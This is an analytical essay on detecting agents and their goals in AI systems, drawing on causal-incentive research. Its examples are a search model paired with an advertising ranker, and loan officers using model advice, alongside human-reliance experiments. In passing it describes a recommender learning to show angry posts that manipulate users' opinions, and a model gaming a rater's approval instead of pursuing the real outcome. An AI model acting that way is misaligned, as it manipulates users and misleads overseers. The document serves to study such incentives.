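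The message "the general source now works better, so use it" could make M switch sources without weighing any consequences. A better test would be to tell M that the specialist source's pages are three years out of date, because M must still work out what that implies for its choice. The experimenter should compare the result with M's responses to a neutral message of the same length and to one that recommends a source without giving a reason. If M follows the unexplained recommendation as often as it switches after the message about the outdated pages, the switch is poor evidence of a goal.

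### Assessing the whole system

Kenton and colleagues define agency by adaptation. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2025) build on that definition to argue that we should assess whole systems, because focusing on single models leads people to underestimate both what these systems can do and the risks they carry. They say a system has functional agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat doesn't meet the last two conditions. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters after failed grasps adapts more deeply than a language model, which adjusts only to its context.

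In a footnote, they say that tools have no agency and that something must explicitly invoke them. This fits the fixed version of T but not the ranker trained on advertising income, which updates its parameters when the payments change, much as the gripper does after a failed grasp. Although M invokes that ranker on every search, the ranker still orders the pages to increase advertising income.

Miehling and colleagues claim that a system can have more agency than any of its parts. For example, tools let a model try things out and learn from the results, and several models that share how confident they are might correct one another. Their position paper has no experiments, and they say such gains are possible but not automatic.

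The whole-system view treats M and the advertising ranker as one component that picks a source and an order together. With a payment of 0.2, this component picks the specialist source and the sponsored order. Its choice changes if we reverse the satisfaction score or turn the payment into a charge. The algorithms therefore label both the score and the payment as utilities and report one agent.

It is harder to say how much this agent values advertising income and satisfaction. If it added them up, it would choose the ordinary order, which is worth 0.8, over the sponsored order, which is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. T picks the sponsored order, so the payment has to count more than 1.5 times as much as satisfaction. If the payment falls to 0.01, T still picks the sponsored order, so the payment has to count more than 30 times as much. No fixed weight works for every payment. A single agent fits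 only if it puts advertising income first and uses satisfaction to choose between options that pay the same. The detailed graph explains the same behaviour with two components that each have one simple aim.

The whole-system view helps more with goals that one model sets for another. If M breaks a task into parts and hands one to the helper, the pair sets some of its own goals, although each model only pursues a goal it received. Miehling and colleagues add that the original request constrains these subgoals less as the chain grows. If each handover kept the user's intention intact 90% of the time, independently of the others, five handovers would keep it intact only 59% of the time. The method would count an agent at every step, but if the instructions passed between models were held fixed, only the first agent would respond to a change in what the user wanted.

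They conclude that somebody needs to monitor the subgoals, that people can't do all the monitoring at the speed these systems run, and that giving the job to another agent raises the same problem again. If engineers trained the monitor on the same satisfaction score as M, terminal edges would run from that score to both rules, and Algorithm 2 would report the monitor and M as one agent.

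## Counting agents when a person decides with a model's advice

Sometimes the component that acts on a model's output is a person. For example, a bank may use a model to recommend which loan applications to approve and leave the final decision to a loan officer. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies people as agents, because people can easily be told that their actions have new consequences, and they usually adapt. They also say that people can be "manipulable like tools" in some settings. An officer who approves whatever the model recommends could be an example.

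### Three officers who look alike

The figures in the loan example are invented. Eighty percent of the loans the model recommends are good. A good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses 1, so approving a recommended loan is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and declining it is worth 0. Three officers approve every loan the model recommends. The experimenter then raises the loss on a bad loan to 10 and tells the officers. Approving is now worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

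The first officer cares about loan results, so she stops approving. The second carries on as before. So does the third, because she gets a bonus of 0.1 for every case she closes the same day. Approving a recommended loan takes one click, while declining one requires a written explanation she can't finish until the next morning. If the bank replaces the bonus with a charge of 0.1, she starts declining.

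A modeller who left the bonus out of the graph would find no arrows into the second or third officer's rule, and would count neither officer as a decision-maker.

The size of the change matters too. Approving breaks even when a bad loan loses 4. If the experimenter raised the loss only to 3, approving would still be worth 0.2, and the first officer would be right to keep approving.

The experimenter must also hold the model fixed. Suppose 40% of the recommended loans go to strong applicants, who repay 95% of the time, and 60% go to middling applicants, who repay 70% of the time, so that 80% of the loans are repaid overall. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 10, lending to a strong applicant is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and lending to a middling one is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. If engineers retrained the model on the new results, it would recommend only the strong applicants, and the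 first officer would do best to approve all of them. An observer would then see her never override the model, however much a bad loan loses.

### Crossing the officers with three models

The bank could use a model that engineers train on loan results, one that they train on the officer's ratings, or a fixed model that nobody retrains and that receives no information about the change. For the model trained on ratings, the officer marks each recommendation as useful or not useful, and the model gets a reward for each "useful" rating.

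To test the models, the experimenter fixes the officer's rule so that the officer follows the advice. When the loss rises to 10 and engineers retrain the first model, it stops recommending middling applicants. The engineers then reverse the second model's reward so that "not useful" earns it, and the retrained model recommends whatever the officer dislikes. No intervention changes the third model.

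Each cell of the table gives the number of agents that Algorithm 2 reports, followed by the terminal edges behind it.

| | Model trained on loan results | Model trained on the officer's ratings | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who stops approving | 1 (loan results → both rules) | 2 (loan results → officer's rule; ratings → model's rule) | 1 (loan results → officer's rule) |
| Officer who still follows the advice | 1 (loan results → model's rule) | 1 (ratings → model's rule) | 0 |
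| Officer who responds only to the bonus | 2 (bonus → officer's rule; loan results → model's rule) | 2 (bonus → officer's rule; ratings → model's rule) | 1 (bonus → officer's rule) |

Five cells contain a 1, but the single agent is not the same in all of them. With the fixed model, it is the officer. In the middle row, it is the model, and the officer is a chance node that passes on the recommendation. In the top left cell, the officer and the model together are the single agent.

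The top left answer is the unreliable one. The officer and the model both respond to loan results, so they get the same colour, as the woman and the kitchen robot did. The bank can separate them the same way, by having an engineer change the model's reward without changing the loans.

The count of 2 in the top row is correct as long as the ratings are in the graph. If a modeller leaves them out, the model still responds to loan results, because the first officer gives lower ratings to recommendations that would lose the bank money. But it would respond even if her approvals ignored its recommendations, since she would still be rating them. The edge is therefore not terminal, the model becomes a chance node, and the count falls to 1. The count then leaves out the model, whose goals are closely related to the officer's.

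The table also depends on how the officers and models adapt to the change. The officers adapt after hearing about it, and the models adapt through retraining. If the bank retrained the fixed model on loan results, the last column would match the first.

### When a reward is learned from people

The table leaves out a non-terminal arrow. When the loss rises, the first officer changes how she rates, and the model trained on her ratings changes what it recommends. The loan results affect the model's rule through its reward. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which maximises predicted clicks instead of actual ones, also depends on a non-terminal arrow.

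The graph has five variables: the user's original opinion, a model of that opinion, the posts that the system shows, the user's opinion after seeing them, and the predicted clicks, which are the system's reward. Predicted clicks depend only on the posts and the model of the original opinion, so in this graph the system has no incentive to change what users think. It still has an incentive to show people things they like, because that raises predicted clicks.

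This can go wrong if engineers fit the click predictor to logs of people who received a week of posts at a time. Suppose a typical new user who is offered a single post clicks on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones. A week of angry posts makes people angrier, and they then click on 70% of angry posts. The predictor will predict 70% for angry posts and 50% for calm ones, so the recommender will learn to show angry posts.

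Suppose people change, so that a week of angry posts no longer affects their opinions. The logs show 40% for angry posts, the engineers refit the predictor, and the recommender switches to calm ones. The recommender has adapted to a change in how its posts influence people. If the experimenter holds the old predictor fixed, the recommender keeps showing angry posts, so the change affects its rule only through the predictor.

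Everitt and colleagues had seen the danger and wrote that the predictor must estimate whether the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. In the example, such a predictor gives 50% and 40% both before and after people change, so the recommender shows calm posts throughout. Kenton and colleagues accept that this is probably the system Everitt and colleagues meant, but object that the five-variable graph is the same for both systems, while the reassuring conclusion is justified for only one.

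Anyone who concludes "no incentive" from the simpler graph is therefore assuming something about how engineers built the reward. In either case, the recommender gains nothing by changing one user's opinion after the engineers have fitted the predictor, but it doesn't follow that its behaviour is independent of how people can be influenced. Counting agents doesn't distinguish the two systems, since each contains one agent with predicted clicks as its utility. To tell them apart, one has to change how people react, refit the predictor, and see whether the recommender changes too. Even a sound graph can't compare the strength of different incentives, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

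The same caution applies to the loan model that learns from ratings. The path from its recommendation to its reward goes through the rating, not the loan, so the simpler graph suggests that repayment is not one of its goals. Under the first officer, it acts as if repayment were a goal, but under an officer who rates advice by how clearly the model explains it, the model would learn to write clear explanations whether or not the loans were repaid.

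### Do people adapt?

Experiments are needed to tell whether a real officer resembles the first one or the second, but many studies of AI advice don't quite address this question. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for example, people accepted or rejected loan requests with an AI that was right in some cases and wrong in others. A wrong recommendation in a single case changes an ordinary variable, so it can show whether people catch mistakes, but not whether they would change their habits if the adviser got worse or if mistakes did more harm.

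In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. They earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy between groups (20%, 40% or 60%) and told about half of the participants how accurate their AI was.

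People who were told that the AI was right only 20% or 40% of the time relied on it significantly less than people who weren't told. Being told that it was right 60% of the time made no difference. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people already expected about that accuracy, so the information gave them no reason to change, just as a loss of 3 gives the first officer no reason to stop approving. Their unchanged reliance therefore isn't a sign of blind trust. When the AI was right 20% of the time, people who weren't told its accuracy did significantly worse after seeing its guesses than they had done alone.

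*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Its participants followed an AI's predictions more often on census data, where the AI was more accurate, than on student data. The effect was small, and the two tasks differed in more than the AI's accuracy.

A response to accuracy can't produce a terminal edge, however, because people care about accuracy for what it leads to. The more relevant experiments change what people stand to gain or lose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their language model got wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. In three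 of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, while others had no money at stake.

The table covers the participants who had access to advice. Each arrow runs from no money at stake to money at stake.

| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | Requests for advice, out of 6 | Correct | Declined to answer |
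|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: on request | 812 | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Study 3: on request, with a reminder of the stakes before each question | 843 | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Study 4: shown automatically | 853 | not applicable | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the rise in declined answers in Study 2. In Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice, so we can estimate how often people overrode it. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, almost everyone who answered correctly or declined must have overridden it. Adding the two columns gives an override rate of about 8% without stakes and 21% with them. These are minimums, since some people will have replaced the AI's wrong answer with a wrong answer of their own.

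By the yes-or-no standard, the people in these experiments count as decision-makers, because their behaviour changed when the payoff changed and the advice stayed the same. A terminal edge requires that this response vanish when answers have no effect on pay. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this, though it is hard to see why the response would persist.

But the response was far from complete. In Study 4, where money was at stake, people with advice lost between 6 and 7 cents a question on average, though declining every question would have lost them nothing. Participants without advice declined 39% of the questions under the same stakes. Nobody had told those with advice how bad it was, so some of their losses reflect ignorance rather than indifference. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) that secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted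 the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the pattern. Because the change was secret, these experiments are poor evidence about how an officer would behave if somebody told her that the AI's accuracy had changed.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Neither the early errors nor the bonus changed how often people corrected the remaining seven figures.

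Both changes were easy to ignore. With a one in ten chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average, and people had to notice the early errors to learn anything from them. A third change did have an effect, as people flagged fewer figures when they had to type in the right value for each one they called wrong. In that respect they behaved like the officer with the speed bonus. She responds to what a decision costs her, and she would look passive to an experimenter who varied only the quality of the result.

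Ability also mattered, because someone who can't recognise a bad recommendation won't override it, however much she cares. People caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions.

These results are all averages over groups. The fall of about 9% in requests for advice in Study 2 could mean that everyone asked slightly less often, or that one person in eleven stopped asking while the others carried on as before. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors than those who liked it, so individual differences are probably large. The evidence supports treating people in general as decision-makers when they take advice from a model, but to find out whether a particular loan officer is one, the bank would have to test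 her.

### An officer who checks one case in five

Suppose the loss on a bad loan rises to 10 and an officer responds by opening the file for one recommended loan in five, picked at random. The file shows whether the applicant is strong or middling. She declines the middling applicants and approves every recommended loan she doesn't check.

A checked case is worth 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 on average, because she approves the 40% who are strong and gets 0 for the rest. An unchecked case is worth −1.2. Her average is therefore

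0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × (−1.2) = −0.92

| Officer's response | Recommendations overridden | Value per recommended loan | Arrow from loan results to her rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | −1.20 | no |
| Checks one in five | 12% | −0.92 | yes |
| Declines everything | 100% | 0 | yes |
| Checks every file | 60% | 0.18 | yes |

The last three officers get the same arrow and the same count of agents, but a bank that relied on the second of them would lose almost as much as if it had let the model approve the loans alone. A report should therefore give the size of the response beside the arrow. One measure is the share of the possible improvement that the officer achieves. The most she could gain is 1.38, by going from −1.20 to 0.18, and she gains 0.28, or a fifth. The override rate is easier to observe, but more overriding isn't always better. The officer who declines everything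 does worse than the one who checks every file, unless checking a file costs more than 0.18.

The override rate before the change matters as much as the rate after it. An officer who has always rejected 12% of recommendations on a hunch, and still does, hasn't responded to the higher loss. Her overrides may be useful to the bank, but they aren't evidence that she is pursuing good loans.

A person may agree with a model because she reached the same answer on her own, so agreement is not evidence that she is following it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines the switch rate as the fraction of cases in which the person moves to the AI's answer, counting only cases where her first answer differed from it. Suppose an officer writes down her own view first and agrees with the model on 70 of 100 applications. After seeing its advice, she switches to its answer on 15 of the other 30. Her final decisions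 match the model's 85% of the time, but her switch rate is 50%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates the rate separately for correct and incorrect advice, which is useful here because a good response to a worse adviser is to accept less of its wrong advice while still accepting its correct advice.

When the choice is a quantity, such as how much to lend, the experimenter can measure how far the person moves toward the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) did this with 400 people choosing pension investments. It measured each person's distance from the AI's recommendation before and after they received it, and estimated how strongly the final distance depended on the starting one. The coefficient would be 0 if everyone had adopted the recommendation and 1 if everyone had ignored it. It was 0.925, with a margin of error that includes 1, and none of the experimental treatments made a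 detectable difference. A yes-or-no test of whether people respond to advice would have been inconclusive, while the coefficient shows that most of them barely moved.

Small responses also take longer to detect. The officer who checks one file in five overrides 12% of recommendations, so there is about an 8% chance that she won't override any of the first 20. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that she merely passes on the model's advice. After 36 recommendations, the chance of that mistake falls to 1%.
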